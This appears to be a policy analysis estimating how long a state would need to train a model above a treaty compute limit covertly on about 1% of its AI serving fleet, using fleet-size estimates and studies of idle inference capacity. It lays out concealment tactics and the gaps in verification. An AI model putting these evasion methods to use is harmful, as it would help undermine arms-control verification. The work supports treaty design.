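# Slow, thinly spread AI training inside a large serving fleet: how long it takes, what it costs and what would detect it

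## What would be forbidden, and why a state might train slowly

An AI training limit is a proposed form of arms control in which states would agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Such an agreement can allow people to keep using existing models, and companies and governments to keep the large fleets of specialised chips that run them. But those chips can also train new models, so a state that wanted a forbidden model could train it slowly on a small part of its lawful fleet.

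### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs it on a batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to that error, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats the process many times. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs the model on new inputs without changing the parameters. An operator's serving fleet is the set of chips it declares as running inference for users.

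Training and serving both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the number in the millions. But training puts more load on the links between chips, because thousands of chips have to keep one set of parameters synchronized, while a small group can answer a user on its own.

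A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation, not how long it takes, so a year-long training run can use the same number of FLOP as a month-long one. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Hardware is usually compared with the Nvidia H100, a chip rated at 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic).

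*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting the number of operations used in training. Operations are fairly easy to define and measure, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Capability has also risen fairly regularly with training computation, which Ord gives as the reason regulators used computation as a proxy for capability.

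A limit on training operations is an imperfect proxy for a limit on capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year unless research slows too (their draft also restricts the research). A finished model also often performs better when its operator uses more inference on each question. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains usually plateau after a few orders of magnitude. A state with a large serving fleet can use this extra inference without breaking any training limit. This probably lowers the value of a secret training run somewhat but doesn't eliminate it, because a better model would benefit from the same fleet.

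### Three thresholds and one proposed ban

A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement or law bans a training run or attaches duties to it. Three thresholds come up often in the debate, and they differ more in legal force than in size.

| Training threshold | Source | Consequence of exceeding it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft agreement | Prohibition | Proposal; no state has adopted it |
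| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra requirements for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Law |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's frontier AI law (Senate Bill 53 of 2025) | Transparency duties, some tied to the firm's revenue | State law |

Neither law forbids training runs, whatever their size. A Biden administration order, no longer in force, also used a threshold of 10^26, and as Ord notes, it only required companies to report.

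The MIRI draft is much stricter and has three tiers. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. The draft bans runs above 10^24. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23, because the parameters of many such models are already public and only large modifications can still be prevented. The counting rule uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to a less precise number format.

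These are low limits by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of that year. They set the reporting line at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and say that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach it, which is true if the chips run near their full rated speed. At 30% utilisation (the share of rated speed that a training job achieves), it takes about 24 days (own arithmetic). The gap between the draft and the California figure matters more, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the size of the smallest run the draft would ban and takes a hundred times as long on the same chips.

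No treaty limits training runs today, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist.

China and the United States, whose consent a limit on training would need most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about such a limit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced a first AI dialogue, held within trade consultations, on 24 September 2026. Within two days both governments had confirmed a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a channel for incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation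 and competition* (2026). Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains that agreement. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nothing that either government announced between September and late November limits training.

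### The slow run

Suppose a limit is in force and one party wants a model above it. It could openly turn its whole fleet over to training. That is fast, but the other parties would probably notice, and the draft lets them respond with anything from sanctions to active disruption. It could instead build a data centre that it never declares. The verifier, the state or body that checks compliance, would then have to find the site, and has decent odds of doing so if the site is large. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to around 10,000.

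The slow run avoids the search because the state runs one training job on chips that it has already declared, in buildings that inspectors may already have visited. The job takes around one percent of the fleet's chip-time (the diverted fraction). It runs at low priority, so that users' requests come first and the service does not visibly degrade. Because the share is small, a large run takes many months. The reference case is a run of 10^26 FLOP on 1% of a fleet of one million H100-equivalents, at 30% utilisation, which takes about thirteen months.

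A state might train inside its serving fleet because this requires no smuggled hardware, unexplained building or new power line, and an inspector who counts its chips would find all of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding chips and checking what known chips do as separate tasks. They describe the second as difficult overall, especially against a well-resourced state that is trying to mislead the checker. They also expect that anyone violating a ban would work covertly and might spread a training run across several modest groups of chips.

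Motive is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues list covert projects backed by states that have joined the agreement among the main threats to it, and they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that believes this may see its own secret training run as insurance rather than aggression. Slow training suits such a government better than one that needs a decisive lead soon.

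### Compute structuring, and why someone has to keep a running total

In compute structuring, a developer splits a training job into pieces that each fall below the reporting limit but together yield the same model. It is the AI counterpart of structuring in finance, where bank customers break a large transaction into several small ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist write that the pieces may run one after another, each starting from the partly trained parameters of the last, or side by side under different accounts or with different cloud companies. They also count it as structuring when a developer disguises the work as something else.

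The slow run differs from structuring, which exploits the way a rule defines a job. The slow run can be a single undivided job, and it relies on being small relative to the rest of the fleet's work. The two are hard to tell apart, though, when a verifier looks at only one day or one chip at a time.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers keep a running total of the computation each customer may be using for training. The provider records each workload's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. It classifies a workload as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as potential training if it exceeds any one of them. For a legal threshold of 10^26 total operations, they suggest flagging workloads from 10^24, so that the provider also tracks the pieces of a larger run. The provider then adds up each customer's flagged workloads over every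 time period, including workloads that ran in parallel while exchanging data, and calls for an inspection if the sum or the combined speed is too high. To cover customers who spread their work across providers, the providers would report to each other or to a central body.

Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold set so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, a delay they call "effectively safe" because the state of the art would have moved on. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. The reference case runs at nearly three times that speed, so on paper it fails their test (own arithmetic).

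I would not rely much on that result. The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and it describes a customer who hides from a cloud provider. With a state's fleet, the provider either belongs to the suspect or answers to it, so the records the test adds up come from the party under suspicion. A three-year delay is also reassuring only while the frontier keeps advancing, and an agreement that halts frontier training would stop much of that advance. The test would also raise false alarms, because a serving fleet of one million H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation performs 10^24 operations in under an hour of ordinary work (own arithmetic). The whole fleet would be flagged as potential training on its first day.

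A running total is therefore not enough to find the slow run, but every threshold needs one. In the reference case the job performs about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, which is below all three thresholds in the table. The job uses the capacity of ten thousand chips, and each chip's share is 10^22 FLOP over the entire thirteen months, or about 2.6 × 10^19 a day (own arithmetic). If an inspector caught a single chip training, its work would be small enough that even the MIRI draft lets anyone do it unreported. That work becomes part of a violation only if the rule adds together all the work that went into one set of parameters, whatever the chip, account, site or month.

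The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers every kind of training but leaves open whether two successive processes on the same parameters count as one run or two. An annex would have to say that they count as one. A ban on all training inside the serving fleet would also close this gap, but it would be cruder and would burden operators who have lawful reasons to adjust their models there. Without one of these rules, an audit of chip-hours or a spot check can show that some training took place without giving the verifier grounds to object.

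Under such a rule, the slow run is a violation. Whether a state could carry it off depends on how long the run would take on a small share of a fleet, how much delay, expense and trouble with unreliable hardware it would involve, and which checks would detect it early enough to matter. The length of the run affects both the drawbacks and the chance of detection, because each extra month leaves the finished model further out of date and gives inspectors another month to look.

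## How long the run takes

A training run lasts as long as the diverted chips need to perform all of its operations:

duration in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (chips × diverted fraction × rated speed × utilisation)

The shortest run that breaks an agreement uses training FLOP equal to the training threshold. A state that wants a bigger model needs more FLOP and has to wait proportionally longer.

The number of chips is the size of the whole serving fleet, measured in H100-equivalents so that one figure can cover both old and new hardware. A diverted fraction of one percent can mean that one chip in a hundred trains all day, or that every chip trains for about fourteen minutes a day. The formula gives the same answer for both, although they would be very different to operate.

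Rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform per second. It depends on the number format, because a chip multiplies short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The four terms in the denominator are multiplied together, so if any one of them is off by a factor of two, the answer is too. Most of the durations below look more precise than their inputs.

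### The reference case

A training job that diverts 1% of a serving fleet of one million H100-equivalents has the capacity of ten thousand chips. Each chip is rated at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format and achieves 30% of that, or 2.97 × 10^14. Together they perform 2.97 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 2.57 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the job reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 389 days (own arithmetic).

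The assumed 30% utilisation is probably generous, since a serving fleet may have slow links between its chips and will interrupt the job whenever users need the chips. The same run takes 3.2 years at 10% utilisation and 292 days at 40%.

The table shows how long four sizes of run take at three diverted fractions, assuming the fleet stays at one million H100-equivalents and 30% utilisation (own arithmetic).

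| Size of run | 0.1% of the fleet | 1% of the fleet | 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 4 days | 19 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 389 days | 39 days | 8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.7 years | 389 days | 78 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 53 years | 5.3 years | 389 days |

The run takes anywhere from less than a day to 53 years, depending mostly on where the agreement sets its threshold and how large a share of the fleet the state is willing to risk using. A tenfold smaller share makes the run exactly ten times longer. Nobody would plan a run that takes even 10 years, so for the largest models, a state with a fleet of this size can't cut its share much below 1% and still finish in a useful time, unless the fleet grows.

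Fleet-days measure the chip-time a run needs, in days of the whole fleet. They equal the diverted fraction times the run's length in days, and they don't change with how thinly the state spreads the run. The reference case uses 1% of the fleet for 389 days, or 3.9 fleet-days, and taking 5% for 78 days uses the same amount. If the operator stopped answering users and put every chip on the run at the same utilisation, it would finish in just under four days.

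A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 0.039 fleet-days, or about 56 minutes of the whole fleet's time, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 19.5 fleet-days. These numbers depend on the size of the fleet. On five million H100-equivalents, the reference run would need 0.78 fleet-days.

### A low threshold doesn't require a slow run

A run would take many months to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the MIRI draft agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A state with the reference fleet could pass that limit in four days on 1% of its chips, or in 39 days on 0.1%. A copy of DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 12 days on 1% (own arithmetic). Inspectors who visit every quarter could miss any of these runs entirely.

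I think this is a weak argument against low thresholds, because the size of the run determines how long the state needs, while the threshold determines how early in that time the state is in breach. Suppose a state wants to train a 10^26 FLOP model and diverts 1% of the reference fleet. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, it is in breach from the fourth day and remains so for another 385 days. Under a ban at 10^26 FLOP, it is in breach only when the model is finished. Under the higher threshold, inspectors who found the job on day 200 would find about 5 × 10^25 FLOP of permitted training and would have to argue about what the state had meant to do next.

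A duty to declare smaller runs would partly solve this. The reference job passes the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 56 minutes. After that, failing to declare the run is a violation, however large a run the state intended.

The remaining case is a state that wants a model only slightly above a low limit, which it can train within a week. The state gains little as long as comparable models are as common as they were in mid-2025, but it gains more as research methods improve. A low threshold therefore still needs checks that work within days, even though the worst violations would take much longer.

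### The model at the end of the run

The size of a run also roughly determines the size of the model it produces. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model processes a token, and the other four come from working backwards from the error.

The rule leaves open how to divide the operations between a large model and a long training text. A common assumption is 20 tokens per parameter, which is meant to give the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. The derivation is then short:

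FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

Setting this to 10^26 and taking the square root gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). At the reference case's pace, the job processes about 47 billion tokens a day.

Model size grows with the square root of computation, so a run a hundred times larger trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. A run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figures are about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens.

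A state with a large serving fleet might prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run for each user, which matters more when use is heavy. With 200 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP yields about 290 billion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens. This choice doesn't change the length of the run, which depends only on the product of parameters and tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters on each token. The rule counts only the parameters in use, so the full model can be several times larger than these figures.

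### How large real fleets are

One million H100-equivalents is a realistic size for a serving fleet, though no longer an exceptional one. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025 OpenAI split its computation roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. That leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving (own arithmetic).

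OpenAI has not published a chip count, but it has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from that figure, using the power draw of common servers and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold over the period. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or also the cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI gives the second reading a 10% chance, and it would cut the estimate to just over a million chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million, with a wider interval. The size of the fleet is probably among the firmer numbers in the formula, because two methods with such different inputs agree closely.

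The even split is less firm, because an agreement that stopped large training runs would free up hundreds of thousands of OpenAI's chips. Serving users is the obvious other use for them, so the whole 1.74 million could then count as a serving fleet.

Google is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those (between 3.1 and 4.5 million) were TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. These figures count chips sold, and a chip takes weeks or months to go into operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. If the delay is one quarter, Google had about 4 million running. About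 half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Google's own models to businesses, so Google might not declare all of its capacity as a serving fleet.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total on the same count, or a little over one million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The reference fleet is thus about the size of all the computing capacity they had obtained through official channels by the end of 2025, including the chips they used for training.

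The true Chinese figure is probably higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing capacity would be smuggled.

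In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. His total includes foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. These are a poor place for a secret state project because foreign companies run the machines, so his figure is too high for our purpose, by an unknown amount.

A day later his colleague published a cross-check that starts from the work the chips have to do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that serving all Chinese users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running without pause. If the installed chips are busy 55% of the time, as it assumes, the serving fleet needs at least 431,000 H100-equivalents. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork, but this is the only one of these Chinese figures that covers serving alone.

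The next table applies the formula to each of these fleets, again with 1% diverted and 30% utilisation (durations are own arithmetic).

| Fleet, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP on 1% | Source of the fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, serving only (minimum) | 0.43 million | 2.5 years | ChinaTalk |
| OpenAI, inference half | 0.87 million | 446 days | Epoch AI |
| Chinese companies, official channels | just over 1 million | just under 389 days | Epoch AI |
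| OpenAI, all uses | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 223 days (178–311) | Epoch AI |
| China, with smuggled chips and foreign cloud | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8) | 139 days (81–216) | ChinaTalk |
| Google, all chips owned | about 5 million | 78 days | Epoch AI |
| Five largest US owners | over 14 million | under 28 days | Epoch AI |

The last row combines Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. To divert 1% of their capacity, an American government would need the secret cooperation of five competing companies. That is hard to imagine, so I would not treat 28 days as a forecast. But the row does show a problem with writing verification rules in percentages. If inspectors overlook discrepancies of up to 1% everywhere, they could miss about 140,000 H100-equivalents in American hands but only 10,000 to 20,000 in Chinese hands, so China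 would have good reason to ask for a tolerance in absolute operations per second.

All of these numbers are also about a year old. In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI's computing capacity would probably grow fourfold again in 2026, which would bring it to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which is twice the reference fleet.

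### Why the number format can double the answer

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by chips' speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the reference case uses 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines the count as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's and multiplied by the number of chips. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed.

With a fleet of one million, taken from Epoch AI's estimates, the reference run takes 195 days at the 8-bit speed and 389 days at the 16-bit speed. The shorter time applies if the state can do all of its training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and still achieve 30% of the higher speed. Developers usually keep at least the more delicate steps in a longer format, so a real run would probably take somewhere between the two times.

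The MIRI draft would count 8-bit operations in full, so a state would gain no legal advantage from using the shorter format. An 8-bit job would reach the limit in half the time.

Halving the 8-bit speed gives the exact 16-bit speed for the H100 and any other chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. It doesn't work for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI counts those by their 16-bit speed, so they run a 16-bit training job twice as fast as their H100-equivalents suggest. Rated speeds may also overstate the performance of some hardware. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI warns that this may not hold for real performance.

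### A growing fleet

The estimates so far are for a fleet that stays the same size for the whole run, which no large fleet has done in recent years. If the fleet keeps growing and the state keeps diverting the same percentage of it, the training gets faster every month.

Let g be the factor by which the fleet's capacity grows in a year, and let T₀ be the run's duration in years on a constant fleet. After t years the capacity is g^t times what it was at the start. Adding up the work from the start to time T gives (g^T − 1) ÷ ln g, in units of what the original fleet would do in a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The run is finished when this equals T₀, so

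T = ln(1 + T₀ × ln g) ÷ ln g

In the reference case, T₀ is about 1.07 years (389 days), and fleet growth of 2.6 times a year shortens the run to about 268 days. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP shortens much more, from 5.3 years to about 1.9 (own arithmetic). Long runs gain the most because they do most of their work late, when the fleet is large. On 0.1% of the fleet, 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.5 years rather than 10.7, which is still slow but no longer impractical. This estimate depends on the fleet growing to more than 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the run.

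The factor of 2.6 is the growth of all AI chips sold worldwide between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, measured by peak 8-bit speed. The estimate is from Epoch AI, and the Russian technology site ixbt.com describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6 in the headline is the growth in how many demanding requests the same chips could serve at once. It is higher because serving depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which both improved more than raw speed did. The 2.6 figure is the better guide to the length of a training run. The gap between the two figures also means that an operator can truthfully say its serving capacity has grown nearly fivefold when its rated operations per second have less than tripled.

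Other measures of growth are similar. Epoch AI finds that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly 6 times in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Single operators can grow faster than the world total. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation grows 4 times a year. Fourfold growth would shorten the reference run to 239 days. China's share of the world total has fallen over time, so its official fleet has grown more slowly than the average. If it only doubles each year, the run takes 292 days (own arithmetic).

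The state gets this speedup only if it keeps moving the job onto new chips. If it instead left the job on the original ten thousand H100-equivalents, the run would take the full 389 days. But as the fleet grew, the job's share of it would fall from 1% to less than 0.4% by the end, making the run less conspicuous.

This is a reason for an agreement to cap the growth of serving fleets as well as the size of training runs. Without a cap, an inspection schedule that suits a 389-day run in the first year will be too slow within a few years, and inspectors will have several times more hardware to cover. One objection is that a cap would mainly restrict lawful services, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. A cap would also freeze the present ratio between American and Chinese fleets, which China has little apparent reason to accept.

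If states did agree on a cap, its effect would depend heavily on the unit it used. Epoch AI rates one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so under a cap on the number of chips, an operator could replace a million H100s one for one and cut the reference run from 389 days to 154. A cap on electrical power would work somewhat better because the newer chip draws more power. But the newer chip also delivers about 1.76 times as much rated speed per watt, so the run would still fall to 221 days (own arithmetic). To keep the run at 389 days, the cap would have to limit rated operations per second, and inspectors would need to know the model of every chip as well as the number of chips.

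## How much of a serving fleet can be used for training

The reference case assumes that a state can take 1% of its fleet's chip-time and use it at 30% utilisation. Large serving fleets normally have far more than 1% to spare, so the chip-time is easy to find. Reaching 30% utilisation is harder because spare chip-time often comes in short pieces and on chips with little free memory.

### Where the spare capacity comes from

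Demand for an AI service rises and falls over the day, and operators buy enough chips for the busiest hours. *Aryl* (2022) describes a production inference cluster where demand peaked for about four hours each night and was lowest before dawn. Demand for language-model services follows a similar pattern. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 24-hour record of requests to Microsoft, demand in the busiest minute was 1.7 times the average. A fleet sized for that minute would be 41% idle on average (own arithmetic). *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix used about 60% of its provisioned capacity, which left a similar share, about 40%, idle.

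Demand also jumps from one second to the next. In three five-minute stretches of the Microsoft record, demand in the busiest second was 1.6 to 4.2 times the average for its stretch. Loading a large model onto a server takes tens of seconds, so an operator can't add servers fast enough to absorb such a burst. It has to keep some servers running at low load and others in reserve for breakdowns.

Even a busy chip leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused. A model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs only two operations with each parameter. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit parameters, so it performs about 3.4 trillion operations a second when generating for a single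 user. That is a third of one percent of its rated speed. It would have to generate for roughly 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied (own arithmetic), and it rarely has enough memory to hold that many long conversations.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Operators spread the experts over several chips, and a chip whose experts receive few tokens finishes early and waits for the others. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (Balmau, Banka and colleagues, 2026) found that these waits took up 8–13% of prompt-processing time even after the operator had balanced the load.

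Gao and colleagues tried to measure all of this together by replaying a day of real requests on eight chips. The chips averaged 18.9% use of their compute units and 14.3% use of their memory. A commercial fleet probably has less slack than this, because the test used a small model (8 billion parameters) and the researchers chose how many chips to give it.

### DeepSeek's servers at night

DeepSeek's figures for its own service show that its V3 and R1 models occupied an average of 226.75 servers, and at most 278, between noon on 27 February and noon on 28 February 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server held eight H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower links. DeepSeek said the average was below the peak because it used all these servers for inference during the day and moved some to research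 and training at night, in an explanation reprinted by the cloud company Atlas Cloud.

The average slack was 18.4% of the peak (1 − 226.75 ÷ 278), which is 51 servers or about 410 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the slack in its service equalled about a fifth of that training cluster. At 30% utilisation, 410 chips could repeat V3's training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 285 days (own arithmetic).

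If the reference fleet had the same slack, it would have about 72 spare fleet-days over 389 days, and the run needs only 3.9. DeepSeek's figures cover one day and nobody outside the company has checked them, but the margin is comfortable even if they are badly unrepresentative.

But this slack disappears at the daily peak. A job that kept its chips all day would need reserve servers during the peak or would slow the service slightly. If the job stopped for a four-hour peak every day, the reference run would take 467 days. Using 1.2% of the fleet for the other twenty hours would avoid that delay (own arithmetic).

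DeepSeek was also already using its slack, as other operators do. They can fill quiet hours with batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer. *HyGen* (2025) describes a system that mixes batch and live requests and raises total throughput by up to 3.87 times over live requests alone. A secret run would displace some of that work. An agreement that stopped most training would instead free capacity, because operators like DeepSeek would have to find other work for servers they had lawfully used for training at night, or leave them idle.

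### Idle arithmetic needs memory to be useful

Training a model takes much more memory than serving it, which requires only the parameters and some working space. The usual 16-bit training method stores 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself (2 bytes), the latest correction to it (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the parameter (4 bytes), and two running averages of past corrections, which help set the size of the next step (8 bytes in total).

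The reference run yields a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters, so its training state takes about 15 TB. One copy needs at least 183 chips with 80 GB of memory each, while 23 of these chips could hold the parameters for serving (own arithmetic). The chips also need room for the intermediate results used in backpropagation. Even with the method Chen and colleagues use, which saves only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest, these results take about 0.25 MB per token for a model of 8 billion parameters. Total memory would be several times larger for a mixture of experts, because every expert needs 16 bytes of training state per parameter.

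None of this is a serious obstacle if the state borrows whole servers, because ten thousand chips have 800 TB of memory in total. It matters much more if the chips keep serving users at the same time. *Harvest* (2026) collects measurements of memory use from several operators. One large cloud company's inference cluster averaged 43%, and ByteDance's production chips averaged 42%. In a third cluster, used to develop language models, half of the chips had more than 75% of their memory occupied. At 43%, an 80 GB chip has about 45 GB free, so the reference model's training state would fit on roughly 320 such chips (own arithmetic). At 75%, only 20 GB is free, and the operator may want that for longer conversations or the next burst of requests.

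The chips that serve a model can have too little memory to train it. Balmau and colleagues serve a model of 30 billion parameters on four 80 GB chips. A second copy of the parameters alone would take another 15 GB per chip. A full training state would take about 120 GB per chip, so it wouldn't fit even if the chips did no serving (own arithmetic).

### Borrowing whole servers or sharing each chip

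Borrowing whole servers is the older and simpler method. *EasyScale* (2022) describes one day on a shared production cluster of more than 3,000 chips, when training jobs used an average of 459 idle chips, or about 15% of the cluster. The jobs returned chips to inference within seconds and reclaimed idle ones within five minutes. Training jobs were much smaller in 2022 than a frontier run is now. With current models, Gao and colleagues find that returning a server to users takes tens of seconds because it must reload the model. This is fast enough for the daily dip in demand but too slow for bursts of demand that last seconds.

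Sharing avoids the reloading because both jobs stay on the chip, and the training job gives way whenever users need the chip. Several groups built systems for this in 2025 and 2026. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the served model's parameters fixed and trains only a small add-on. The serving and training jobs can then use the same copy of the parameters, and the add-on needs little memory.

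The table gives four measured results, all for LoRA. Balmau and colleagues compare their system, BubbleTea, with LLMStation, a system from 2025.

| Set-up | Training speed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaServe on four A100 chips, with Nutanix's requests | 39% more than one of the four chips achieves when set aside for training | Responses 45% slower on average than with three chips serving and one training |
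| DeltaServe on one consumer chip, training only in gaps between requests | 507 tokens a second, against 934 when it also trains during requests | Responses 2% slower on average than with serving alone |
| BubbleTea on four A100 chips, with Microsoft's requests | 3.3 times LLMStation's | Wait for the first token up 3% at the 90th percentile |
| An ordinary training program beside serving, same test as BubbleTea | One fourteenth of BubbleTea's | The same wait up 18% |

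Uncoordinated sharing works poorly. In other tests at high load, the ordinary training program pushed the server past its capacity, so requests queued up and the wait for the first token rose to 6 to 12 times its normal length. The coordinated systems do much better. DeltaServe met its response-time limits for every request, although those limits were loose enough to allow the 45% slowdown.

The 39% gain is large partly because the chip set aside for training in the comparison was slow. DeltaServe processed 1,418 training tokens a second on a model of 8 billion parameters. LoRA takes roughly four FLOP per parameter per token, because it doesn't compute updates for the fixed parameters. DeltaServe's training therefore used about 3.6% of the four chips' rated speed, while the dedicated chip reached about 10% of its rated speed. At 30% utilisation, that one chip would have trained about twice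 as fast as DeltaServe did on all four (own arithmetic).

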